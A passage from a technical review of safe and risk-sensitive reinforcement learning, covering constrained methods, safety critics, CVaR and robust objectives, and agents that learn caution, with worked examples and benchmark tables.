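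Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25. CSPO finished below the limit on all nine tasks, with average costs from 4.8 to 24.5. CPO's average cost was 33.3 on one navigation task and 27.4 on another. The standard Lagrangian method exceeded the limit on four tasks, by 0.5 to 5.5. A method's reward means little without its cost. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, two older methods earned more reward than the paper's new method but failed to find a policy within the cost limit.

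*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest of these comparisons, with agents trained on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a cost limit of 25. Most of the methods in the table build on PPO, a standard learning algorithm. A policy counts as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below the limit, and a "win" is the highest reward among the safe policies.

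| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe in | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier with a controller | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the safety budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Bounds cost within a trust region | 83% | 6 |
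| CRPO | Alternates between improving reward and reducing cost | 58% | 3 |

The plain Lagrangian method was the safest but rarely earned the highest reward. The ranking depends partly on settings unrelated to safety. On one task, a tighter limit on the size of PPO's updates raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the agents' sensor readings with camera images, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks.

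All these methods estimate the average cost from a limited number of runs. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, train in many simulations at once and see only a short piece of an episode in each. They use these pieces to estimate the cost of a whole episode, then require that estimate plus a safety margin to stay within the limit. Part of the margin covers sampling error and shrinks as the number of simulations grows. So the agent is more careful when it has less data, but only about the average of a cost the designer has already defined.

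### Safety critics

A *safety critic* is a network that predicts the future cost of an action before the agent takes it. Early in training, it has been trained on few failures and may underestimate the danger. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) therefore trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Training raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the agent's stored experience, so untried actions are rated as more dangerous.

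The agent improves its policy by following the critic's gradient, the direction in which predicted cost falls fastest. If the critic overestimates cost so widely that everything looks dangerous, the gradient gives little guidance. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *Uncertain Safety Critic* (USC), which concentrates the overestimation where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high.

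USC scores uncertainty by how much a stored example could change the critic. Let $g$ be the gradient of the predicted cost $Q_C(s,a)$ with respect to the critic's parameters, and $g_i$ the same gradient for example $i$ in a batch of $B$. The score is

$$u(s,a) = g^\top\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Bigr)^{-1} g$$

where $\delta$ is now a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score is low if many examples in the batch pull the critic's parameters in the same direction, and high if few do. Suppose all gradients have length 1 and $\delta = 1$. An example that shares its direction with 98 others scores 1/100, while one with a direction to itself scores 1/2.

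USC weights its conservatism by $\log(1+u)$, and doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. The two examples get weights of 0.01 and 0.41, or 0.02 and 0.81 when doubled. Ordinary critic training fits $Q_C(s,a)$ to the observed cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state. USC adds a term, scaled by the weight, that raises the predicted cost of the stored action relative to random alternatives in the same state.

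After each update, USC also assigns a target cost to each of the most uncertain examples by interpolating between the nearest examples for which the critic's uncertainty is low. Without this step, costs were higher in all six tasks. But interpolation adds no new observations. It assumes that similar situations have similar costs, which is wrong at the edge of an unfamiliar hazard.

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on four car navigation tasks, a robot arm and a running robot. The table gives average reward / average cost per episode, with each task's cost threshold in brackets.

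| Task | No constraint | Standard critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
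| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The headline result for USC is about 40% fewer safety violations, which fits the comparison with the unconstrained agent. USC's cost was 37% lower than that agent's on CarButton1 and 42% lower on average across the six tasks. Compared with the standard critic, USC had lower costs on three tasks and higher costs on the other three, though it earned much more reward on CarButton2. USC's average cost was still above the listed threshold on four of the six tasks.

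The other headline figure, an 83% reduction in cost-gradient error, comes from CarGoal2 alone, where the error fell from 0.58 with the standard critic to 0.10 with USC. The conservative critic's error was 1.95, which supports the claim that uniform overestimation makes the gradient less accurate.

Another method, *SHAPO* (2026), makes the policy update more cautious. Rare unsafe actions affect the update more than they would an ordinary one, and rare safe actions affect it less. Adding SHAPO to existing algorithms improved both their safety and their efficiency.

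### Hazards that nobody listed

All of these methods need someone to define the cost beforehand. If the coffee robot's designer assigns a cost to spills and burns but forgets about vases, breaking one adds no cost. The robot can then reach straight across even under a limit of zero, and the multiplier will not rise when the vase breaks. The benchmarks contain such gaps by design. In one CRAX task, a robot pushing a block past hazards incurs a cost if it touches them, but the block can pass through them freely.

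A critic that tracks its own uncertainty does not close this gap. It estimates how uncertain the cost of an action is, but the designer still has to define what counts as a cost. Even if the designer includes broken vases, USC adjusts its conservatism only for situations in the agent's stored experience, and a robot trained without vases has no stored situations that include them.

Defenders of constraints can reply that an explicit limit is easier to audit than a penalty included in the reward. An inspector can read the definition of the cost, measure the average and compare it with the limit, but can't tell from a penalty of 5 per collision how many collisions to expect. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that keeping cost separate from reward stops an agent from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. This is an advantage, but only for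 harms that the cost includes.

Designers can also learn the cost from data. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents SafeQIL, which learns how to stay safe by using expert behaviour instead of a list of constraints. It was the only method in the comparison to rank highly for both safety and efficiency on every benchmark. Expert behaviour can reveal rules that nobody thought to write down, such as going round a vase, but only if the demonstrations include a vase.

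### Does a constrained agent seek information?

A standard CMDP assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it has no need to inspect or ask. If the model includes something hidden, a cost limit can make information valuable. Suppose the only danger on the fast route is a bridge that is out on 30% of days, and crossing it on those days always causes a collision. The car can check the bridge first, which lowers its reward by 1. If it checks every day and takes the slow route when the bridge is out, its expected reward is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 - 1 = 7.8$ and its expected cost is $0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.015$. This reward is higher than the 6.8 it could earn within the limit without checking. With no limit, the car would not check, because it could earn 10 by always taking the fast route.

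The designer has to include both the hidden bridge and the option of checking it in the model, and the benchmark tasks above have no separate action for inspecting or asking. Information also matters during training, when the agent is still learning how its environment works. Wendl and colleagues observe that constrained methods that scale to large problems often don't consider which data would be most informative. Their own algorithm explores deliberately while staying within the limit throughout learning. But if the cost function leaves out vases, even an agent that explores this way has no safety reason to ask about the vase, because no answer from the owner could change its expected cost.

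## What do risk-sensitive objectives change?

Risk-sensitive objectives keep a single reward signal but change what the agent maximises, from the average return to a quantity that gives bad outcomes more weight. The designer usually sets this extra weight with one number. Unlike a cost limit, which protects only against harms that someone has listed, these objectives don't need a list of harms.

### Three objectives

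Suppose a car can take route A, which gives a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, or route B, which always gives a return of 5. Route A gives 7 on average, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define it as an average of quantiles:

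$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du$$

where $q(u)$, the *value at risk* at level $u$, is the return at quantile $u$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, half of the worst cases on route A pay −20 and the other half pay 10, for an average of −5, so the agent takes route B. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, route A's CVaR is $10 - 3/\alpha$. That is 7 at $\alpha = 1$, where CVaR is simply the mean, and 5 at $\alpha = 0.6$, where the agent switches routes.

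*Entropic* or exponential utility uses all the outcomes but gives low ones much more weight. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the objective and its approximation for small $\beta$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta R}\bigr] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\text{Var}[R]$$

Here $R$ is the return, and a negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse. Route A is worth 6.56 at $\beta = -0.01$ and 4.03 at $\beta = -0.05$, and the agent switches to B at about −0.037. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the value an agent loses while learning under this objective grows exponentially with both the size of $\beta$ and the length of an episode.

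A *robust* objective guards against the worst model in a set $\mathcal{M}$ that the designer considers possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[R]$$

If the chance of −20 on route A can range from 5% to 30%, A's worst-case average is 1 and the agent takes B. If the range stops at 15%, A's worst-case average is 5.5 and the agent takes A. The designer doesn't have to say how likely each model is, but the agent's choice depends on how wide a range of models the designer allows. A less conservative version, k-of-N optimisation, averages over the worst $k$ of $N$ sampled models.

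CVaR is itself a kind of worst case. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes it as the lowest average an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary can raise the probability of −20 from 0.1 to 0.5, which again gives −5. But the adversary can't raise a probability of zero, so CVaR offers no protection against an outcome the agent considers impossible.

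### The same gamble in two versions

So far, the reward on route A has varied randomly from trip to trip. Now suppose that it is either 10 on every trip or −20 on every trip, and that the agent gives the second possibility a 10% chance. For a single trip, the mean is still 7 and the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is still −5.

Over many trips the two versions differ greatly, because one trip resolves the uncertainty only when it is epistemic. The table shows the average total reward over 100 trips, then the CVaR of that total at $\alpha = 0.2$.

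| Policy | Danger is chance | Danger is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take B | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Always take A | 700 / 570 | 700 / −500 |
| Try A once, keep it if it pays 10, otherwise take B | 680 / 510 | 948 / 738 |

When the danger comes from chance, good and bad trips partly cancel out, and the agent learns nothing from a single trial. The agent that tries A once will sometimes give up a good route after one unlucky trip. If the danger comes from ignorance instead, an agent that cannot change its policy has a 10% chance of losing 2,000 because it repeats the same mistake every time, while an agent that can learn loses 20 once and then switches.

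An agent that applies CVaR to each trip separately misses this difference. It takes route B every time and never learns which version it is in. If CVaR is applied to the whole series instead, trying A has the higher CVaR when the series has at least six trips, provided that the car survives the −20 loss.

### Learning the spread of returns

To maximise CVaR, an agent needs more than the average return of each action. *Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole distribution of returns. In QR-DQN, a common version, the network outputs estimates of evenly spaced quantiles of the return for each action. With ten quantiles, a well-trained network would output one value of −20 and nine values of 10 for route A. The average of the lowest two is the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$.

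The network learns each quantile from a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the penalty per unit of error is $1-\tau$ when the estimate is too high and $\tau$ when it is too low. At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates, so the estimate settles where about 10% of returns fall below it. Each target is the reward just received plus a discounted quantile predicted for the next state.

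This procedure can pick up randomness in the rewards because it shows up in the training data, but the data may show no sign of what the agent doesn't know. If every training trip on route A gave a reward of 10, all ten quantiles move to 10, and the network may predict the same for a new road that looks similar but gives −20. A narrow spread of quantiles can therefore mean either that an action is safe or that the agent has never seen it go wrong.

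An ensemble of distributional networks can separate the two. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) splits the total variance of the predicted quantiles $\theta_\tau$, across quantile levels $\tau$ and networks $\psi$, into

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[\mathbb{V}_\psi(\theta_\tau)\bigr]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{V}_\tau\bigl[\mathbb{E}_\psi(\theta_\tau)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

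If two networks both predict one quantile at −20 and nine at 10, the first term is 0 and the second is 81. If one network predicts 10 for every quantile and the other predicts −20, the first term is 225 and the second is 0.

Even a network's estimate of how much returns vary by chance can be wrong. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) audited 33 agents trained with three distributional algorithms on simplified Atari games. Prasad restarted the games from the states where a network predicted the sharpest trade-off in risk between its two best actions, and played 2,000 continuations per action. Depending on the game and algorithm, the results refuted 40% to 95% of these predictions and confirmed none. In some Breakout states the ball was already lost and every continuation gave the same return, yet the network predicted a wide spread.

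The audit could detect real risk. In a test corridor where the agent chose between a sure reward and a visible coin-flip gamble, it confirmed 97% of the predicted trade-offs, so these networks can learn randomness when it is prominent and varies clearly from state to state. In the Atari games, much of the predicted spread was a by-product of training, and acting on it helped in one game and hurt in another. QR-DQN's CVaR ranking picked the safer action in 81% of the tested Breakout states, against 44% for a rule that ignored risk, but in only 34% of those in Seaquest, against 63%. Training agents to maximise CVaR did not fix the predictions, and a five-member ensemble helped only partly.

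### Aversion to ignorance

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis made an early case for applying risk aversion to epistemic uncertainty directly. They argued that a system such as a self-driving car operates in a nearly deterministic world, where most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Their agent has a belief $\xi$ over possible MDPs $\mu$ and maximises

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \int \exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[R]\bigr)\,d\xi(\mu)$$

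The exponential now applies to each model's *expected* return, which averages over the chance outcomes within that model. With $\beta = -0.05$, the chance version of route A has one model with an expected return of 7, so its value is 7 and the agent takes A. The ignorance version has two models with expected returns of 10 and −20, so its value is 4.03 and the agent takes B. Ordinary exponential utility gives 4.03 in both cases. The same paper also defines an epistemic CVaR, which averages the expected returns of the worst models under the belief.

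For small problems, the algorithm computes each action's value in every candidate model, then chooses the action with the highest average utility under its belief over the models. As experience concentrates this belief on one model, the risk aversion fades automatically.

The experiments were less persuasive than the idea. In a gridworld, over about 100 runs, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing only slightly in how often they fell. In an option-pricing task, the CVaR agent and the agent with $\beta = -0.001$ were overly cautious, while those with $\beta = -0.01$ and $-0.1$ behaved much like an ordinary agent. A more negative $\beta$ should make an agent more cautious, so this reversed order suggests that training noise mattered more than the objective.

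Later work has mostly built on distributional networks. Eriksson, Dimitrakakis and two co-authors combined them with ensembles in SENTINEL in 2022. *DRL-ORA* (2023) adjusts risk aversion during learning to hedge against epistemic uncertainty. Prasad's results raise a concern about these methods, because an ensemble of networks with spurious spreads can still give unreliable risk estimates.

### Plans that look wrong later

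*Static* CVaR is the CVaR of the total return, evaluated from the start of an episode. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show that the best plan under this objective can look wrong partway through. In their example, the agent earns 2 with probability 0.9 and reaches a second decision with probability 0.1. There it can take a certain 0 or a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

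Let $\alpha = 0.1$. At the start, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those that reach the second decision. Gambling there averages 0.7 and the sure option gives 0, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the agent reapplies $\alpha = 0.1$ when it reaches that decision, it considers only the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes, which average −2, and takes the sure 0. This reversal is called *time inconsistency*. Distributional agents that reapply the same $\alpha$ at every step are prone to it, and Moghimi and Ku (2025) note in *Beyond CVaR* that these agents' policies are optimal for neither static CVaR nor its step-by-step alternative.

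That alternative is *nested* CVaR, which applies the measure at each step to the CVaR of the next:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl[R_0 + \gamma\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[R_1 + \gamma\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[R_2 + \cdots]]\bigr]$$

A risk measure is time-consistent if a plan that is sure to look at least as good as another at the next step also looks at least as good now. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard conditions, every time-consistent risk measure has a nested form.

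The drawback is that caution compounds. After four random steps at $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent focuses on an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In a longer version of Gagne and Dayan's example, a nested agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5.

The other remedy is to commit to the original plan, which requires changing $\alpha$ between decisions. By the second decision the bad luck has already happened, so the agent should raise $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 and maximise the average. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that the right sequence of levels is hard to derive. Moghimi and Ku compute it from the learned return distributions, but only to explain a policy they have already optimised.

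A committed agent can become bolder after things go wrong, which is a safety concern. In Gagne and Dayan's gridworld, the committed agent kept heading for its goal even along the edge of a lava pit. An agent that reapplied $\alpha$ turned back after slipping towards the lava, and the nested agent quit at the start.

An agent can find the committed plan by adding its reward so far to the state. Optimising CVaR then reduces to minimising the expected shortfall below a threshold, but in the classic formulation the agent gets feedback on the shortfall only when the episode ends. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) instead reward each reduction in the shortfall as it happens. With a threshold of 5, no discounting and rewards of 2, 2 and 3, the shortfall falls from 5 to 3, then 1, then 0, so the agent receives 2, 2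 and 1. They prove that repeated updates converge to the correct values from any bounded starting estimate, which the classic formulation does not guarantee.

Godbout and Durand prove that in some MDPs, no single policy that tracks the current risk level instead of the reward is optimal for every starting level. Tracking the risk level had looked simpler because the level always lies between 0 and 1.

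### Learning only from failure

A standard way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and improve the policy using only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the agent discards 95% of its episodes, including the best ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls the result *blindness to success*.

In one example, the short path through a maze passes a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. Meeting the guard brings an average penalty of 32, and reaching the goal brings a reward of 16. A long path avoids the zone and has the best CVaR. But the agent learns only from the worst 5% of episodes, and early in training these are all episodes in which it met the guard or never reached the goal. It therefore never learns from an episode that took the long path.

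Learning can also stop. If a quarter of episodes have the same lowest return and the agent trains on the worst 5%, all the episodes it trains on have the same return, so it cannot learn which actions are better. Greenberg and colleagues prove that in this case, with batches of 400 episodes, the chance of learning resuming within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million. To avoid this, they start by training on all episodes ($\alpha = 1$) and gradually lower $\alpha$. They also sample more episodes with dangerous conditions, which requires some control over the training environment.

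Mead and colleagues keep every episode but count any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that the method finds a CVaR-optimal policy if the cap equals the value at risk of such a policy. For the two routes at $\alpha = 0.2$, the right cap is 5. Route A then averages $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 20 = 2.5$, and the agent correctly prefers B. With a cap of 10, it would take A. Without discounting, the cap produces the same step-by-step rewards as Muni and colleagues' method.

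The right cap is unknown at first, so the agent estimates it as it trains. In a continuous version of the guarded maze, all six runs with capping found the safe path, compared with two of six using a stronger version of the standard method. No run with the original method reached the goal. The results depended heavily on the minimum cap, however, and in the mazes a cap set too high led agents to take the risky short path.

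CVaR is an average of quantiles, so Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a second learning signal that trains those quantiles directly and can draw on all episodes. In maze, lunar lander and pole-balancing tasks, their method reliably learned to avoid the random penalties, while return capping earned high returns but did not always avoid the penalties. The method has no proof of convergence from an arbitrary start, and the tasks were designed to make risk-averse behaviour easy to recognise.

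### What risk aversion costs

Moghimi and Ku's trading task shows how much an agent can give up. The table compares four versions of their algorithm.

| Objective | Average return | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.43 | −1.36 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.78 | −0.44 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.56 | −0.21 |
| Half average, half CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ | 1.11 | −0.68 |

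Switching the objective from average return to CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ removed most of the loss in the worst fifth of cases but reduced the average return by 61%. The mixed objective removed half of that loss and reduced the average return by 22%, so pure CVaR often reduces return more than a designer needs to accept.

If the rewards are right, −20 already measures how bad the accident is, so an agent that takes route B loses 2 per trip without any benefit. This is a good argument against caution when trips are many, independent and survivable. It is weaker when one accident ends the series, or when every copy of the agent repeats the same mistake because they share a fixed policy. Designers also rarely know that their rewards are right for rare disasters, so extra weight on the worst outcomes is a reasonable hedge.

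The choice of risk level is harder to justify. On the two routes, $\alpha = 0.5$ selects B and $\alpha = 0.7$ selects A, and nothing in the task favours either value. Muni and colleagues' algorithm learns policies for all levels in one run, so a designer can at least compare the results before choosing. *DRL-ORA* sets the level according to how much the agent knows. With either method, someone still has to decide how much average return to give up for safety.

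Aversion to ignorance can also discourage an agent from learning. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis found that risk-averse policies explored less. In a simulation by Gagne and Dayan, the most risk-averse learner stayed with a failing option three trials longer than a risk-neutral learner, because it knew even less about the alternative. The coffee robot shows the same tendency if it maximises CVaR over its three possibilities about the vase. It asks the owner when $\alpha$ is above 2/3 and goes round without asking when $\alpha$ is below 2/3.

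## Can caution be learned instead of specified?

An agent that is averse to uncertainty will act cautiously only if it can tell which of its options is safe. Designers often tell it, by naming a safe action or writing a fallback policy. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, first posted in 2021 and published in October 2025, Mohammedalamen and colleagues showed that an agent can sometimes learn which options are safe from ordinary training data. In their method, the designer chooses how averse to uncertainty the agent should be, but doesn't label any state as dangerous or any action as safe.

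### The algorithm

The agent first trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict rewards in familiar situations. This ensemble serves as its belief about the true reward function.

The agent then computes a policy with *k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation* (k-of-N CFR), which builds on work from 2012 by Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*. They treat the search for a robust policy as a game between two players, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player chooses the policy. The other sees $N$ models drawn at random from the belief and picks the $k$ that are worst for that policy. Each round has four steps:

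1. Draw $N$ reward models from the ensemble.
2. Compute what the current policy would earn under each, and keep the $k$ models under which it earns least.
3. Average those $k$ models into one reward function. Under that function, compute each action's regret, which is how much more the action would earn than the current policy.
4. Add each action's regret to its running total, then choose actions in proportion to their totals, counting negative totals as zero.

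The last step is *regret matching*. If $R_t(s,a)$ is the total for action $a$ in state $s$ after $t$ rounds, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\max(0, R_t(s,a))}{\sum_b \max(0, R_t(s,b))}$$

Suppose the agent can either guess or ask for help. Four models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 for guessing, and all four predict 0.25 for help. The agent starts by choosing each option half the time, then updates its policy using only the $k = 2$ of the $N = 4$ models under which it earns least. These are the last two, which give guessing an average reward of 0.05. The policy earns an average of 0.15 under them, so help has a regret of +0.10 and guessing has a regret of −0.10. In the next round, the agent always asks for help. With $k = 4$, it would use all four models, value guessing at 0.4 and always guess.

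The ratio $k/N$ therefore sets the degree of caution. In this example, help is already the better choice at $k = 3$, because the three lowest predictions average 0.23. As $N$ grows with $k/N$ fixed, the objective approaches CVaR at $\alpha = k/N$, applied to the agent's models instead of chance outcomes. Mohammedalamen and colleagues write "1-of-20" for their most cautious policy and "10-of-10" for one that averages the models it draws.

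### Why the models agree about help

The algorithm can only favour the help action if the models agree about its reward in situations they have never seen. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain this agreement through the last layer of the network, which predicts the reward for action $a$ on input $x$ as

$$\hat r(x,a) = w_a^\top h(x) + b_a$$

Here $h(x)$ contains the features the network computes from the input, $w_a$ contains the weights for that action, and $b_a$ is a constant. If the help action gave a reward of 0.25 on every training image, the features are useless for predicting its reward. Any preference for small weights during training then pushes $w_a$ towards zero and $b_a$ towards 0.25. As a result, the network predicts a reward of about 0.25 for the help action on any image, including a picture of a boot.

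For the other actions, the reward did depend on the image, so the weights cannot go to zero. Each network has learned its own way of recognising a 7, and the networks can produce very different outputs for a boot. The agent learns that help is dependable because the reward for help never varied, without being told that help is special.

### Unfamiliar images

In the first task, the agent sees an image and picks one of eleven actions. It trains on 60,000 handwritten digits, where naming the right digit earns 1, naming a wrong one earns 0, and the eleventh action, help, always earns 0.25. It then sees images of clothing or handwritten letters, with no rewards to learn from. Each decision stands alone, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead.

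Mohammedalamen and colleagues optimised either one policy over the whole collection of new images or a separate policy for each image. The table shows how often the agent asked for help. The greedy baseline follows a single reward model, and its figures are for the separate-image case.

| New images | 1-of-20, whole collection | 1-of-20, image by image | Greedy baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% | about 2% |
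| Letters | 6% | 68% | about 1% |

The large gap between the first two columns comes from how the algorithm picks the worst models. Suppose one model predicts that guessing earns 0.8 on a shirt and 0 on a shoe, while another predicts the reverse. If the algorithm picks the worst model separately for each image, the predicted reward for guessing is always 0, so asking for help is better. If it picks one model for both images, guessing averages 0.4 under either model, which beats the 0.25 from asking for help. A policy optimised over thousands of images can rely on errors cancelling out in this way. That is reasonable if only the average matters, but not if one bad mistake would be a disaster.

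When the most cautious policy did not ask for help on a letter, it was usually one that looks like a digit, such as I, L, O, S or Z. The policy answered "0" for almost every letter O. Nothing about a round shape would make the models disagree, so more aversion to uncertainty would have made little difference here.

Caution reduced accuracy and reward only slightly on familiar digits. When optimised image by image, the 1-of-20 policy was right on 96.9% of the test digits and asked for help on 2.8%, while the 10-of-10 policy was right on 99.4% and almost never asked for help. Their average rewards were about 0.976 and 0.994.

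The reward for help also affects how cautious the agent is. The next table shows what the 1-of-20 policy did on familiar digits, again image by image, when the designers changed that reward.

| Reward for help | Right | Asked for help | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 96.9% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

With a reward of 0.5 for asking for help, the cautious policies asked instead of making practically every error, but also made some unnecessary requests. On unfamiliar images, they asked nearly all the time. With a reward of 0.1, they asked much less, which makes sense because guessing a digit at random would earn about the same on familiar images. The designer still has to choose the reward for asking, but does not have to specify that asking is safe.

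### No obvious safe action

A designer could handle the first task with a simple detector that tells the agent to choose the help action, action eleven, whenever an image looks unfamiliar. Mohammedalamen and colleagues agree that this would be easy and effective. Their second task rules out this approach by removing the help action. Naming digit $a$ now earns $a + 1$ if it is right and $-(a+2)/9$ if it is wrong, so answering "0" can win 1 or lose 0.22, while answering "9" can win 10 or lose 1.22.

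These stakes make every answer equally good on average for an agent with no idea which digit it is looking at. The chance of being right is then 1 in 10, so the expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{10}(a+1) - \frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{a+2}{9} = -0.1$$

for every $a$. An agent that only cares about the average has no reason to prefer low digits, but a cautious agent does, because a wrong answer then costs less. On clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies did choose lower digits than the less cautious policies. The differences were smaller on letters when the agent optimised over the whole collection, though the policies still ranked in order of caution.

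The third task keeps these stakes and adds a help action that is only sometimes available, with an extra input indicating when it is. Asking for available help gives a reward of 0.05, which is better than any wrong answer and worse than any right one. Asking when help is unavailable gives −1.22, the same as the worst possible mistake. On unfamiliar images, the cautious policies often asked for help when it was available. When it was not, they never asked and switched to low-stakes answers. The agent had learned that the safe action depended on whether help was available, which a fixed rule for unfamiliar images would not take into account.

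Here caution reduced accuracy on familiar digits more. When optimised image by image with no help available, the 1-of-20 policy was wrong on 11.5% of the test digits, compared with 0.7% for 10-of-10. When a mistake on one digit can be several times worse than a mistake on another, a policy that relies on its most pessimistic model will probably sometimes give a low-stakes answer to a digit it could have read. The 5-of-10 policy was wrong on only 0.9%, so milder caution avoided most of the extra errors.

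### Too little data, too little caution

An agent trained on less data might be more cautious, because it is more uncertain. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested this by training agents on 1%, 10% and 100% of the digits in the first task. They also added random noise to the rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a single example would no longer reveal the value of help.

With 1% of the data, lowering $k/N$ did not make the agent ask for help more often on unfamiliar images, because the models had not learned that asking for help gives a small but steady reward. If one model predicts a reward of 0.4 for asking for help on a picture of a boot and another predicts 0.1, asking for help looks risky too. An agent that is averse to uncertainty needs enough data to learn that an option is safe before it can choose it as the safe option.

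With 10% of the data, greater aversion to uncertainty again led to more requests for help, and the effect was stronger than with the full dataset. The likely reason is that 6,000 examples are plenty for learning a constant, but the models' other predictions differ more from one another. The results of image-by-image optimisation on familiar digits show that caution can be counterproductive when data are scarce.

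| Training images | 10-of-10 wrong | 1-of-20 wrong | 1-of-20 asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| 6,000 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 9.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

With 600 images, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help more often than the 10-of-10 policy and still made twice as many mistakes. A poorly trained ensemble has some very bad members, and the most cautious policy gives those members the most influence.

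### Slowing down for obstacles

The driving task tests whether the agent can be cautious over a sequence of actions. The agent trains with obstacles only on the shoulders, then encounters them in the lanes too. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 reward models on every transition possible in the training version, so the agent's remaining uncertainty did not come from a lack of data about that version.

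The less cautious policies drove at full speed almost all the time, as they had in training. Lower values of $k/N$ led to slower driving and to fewer, slower collisions. The agent slowed down because some of its models predicted that hitting an obstacle in the lane would bring as large a penalty as hitting one on the shoulder, and that penalty grows with speed. It had no rule to slow down when unsure.

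A small minority of models can be enough to slow the car down. Suppose 5% of the models extend the penalty to the lanes. They have a weight of only 5% in a plain average, but a random draw of 20 models includes at least one of them 64% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. The 1-of-20 rule keeps whichever model is worst for the current policy. For a policy that drives fast into obstacles, that will usually be one of the models with the penalty. If none of the 2,000 models extended the penalty, no choice of $k$ and $N$ would slow the car down.

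### The convergence guarantee

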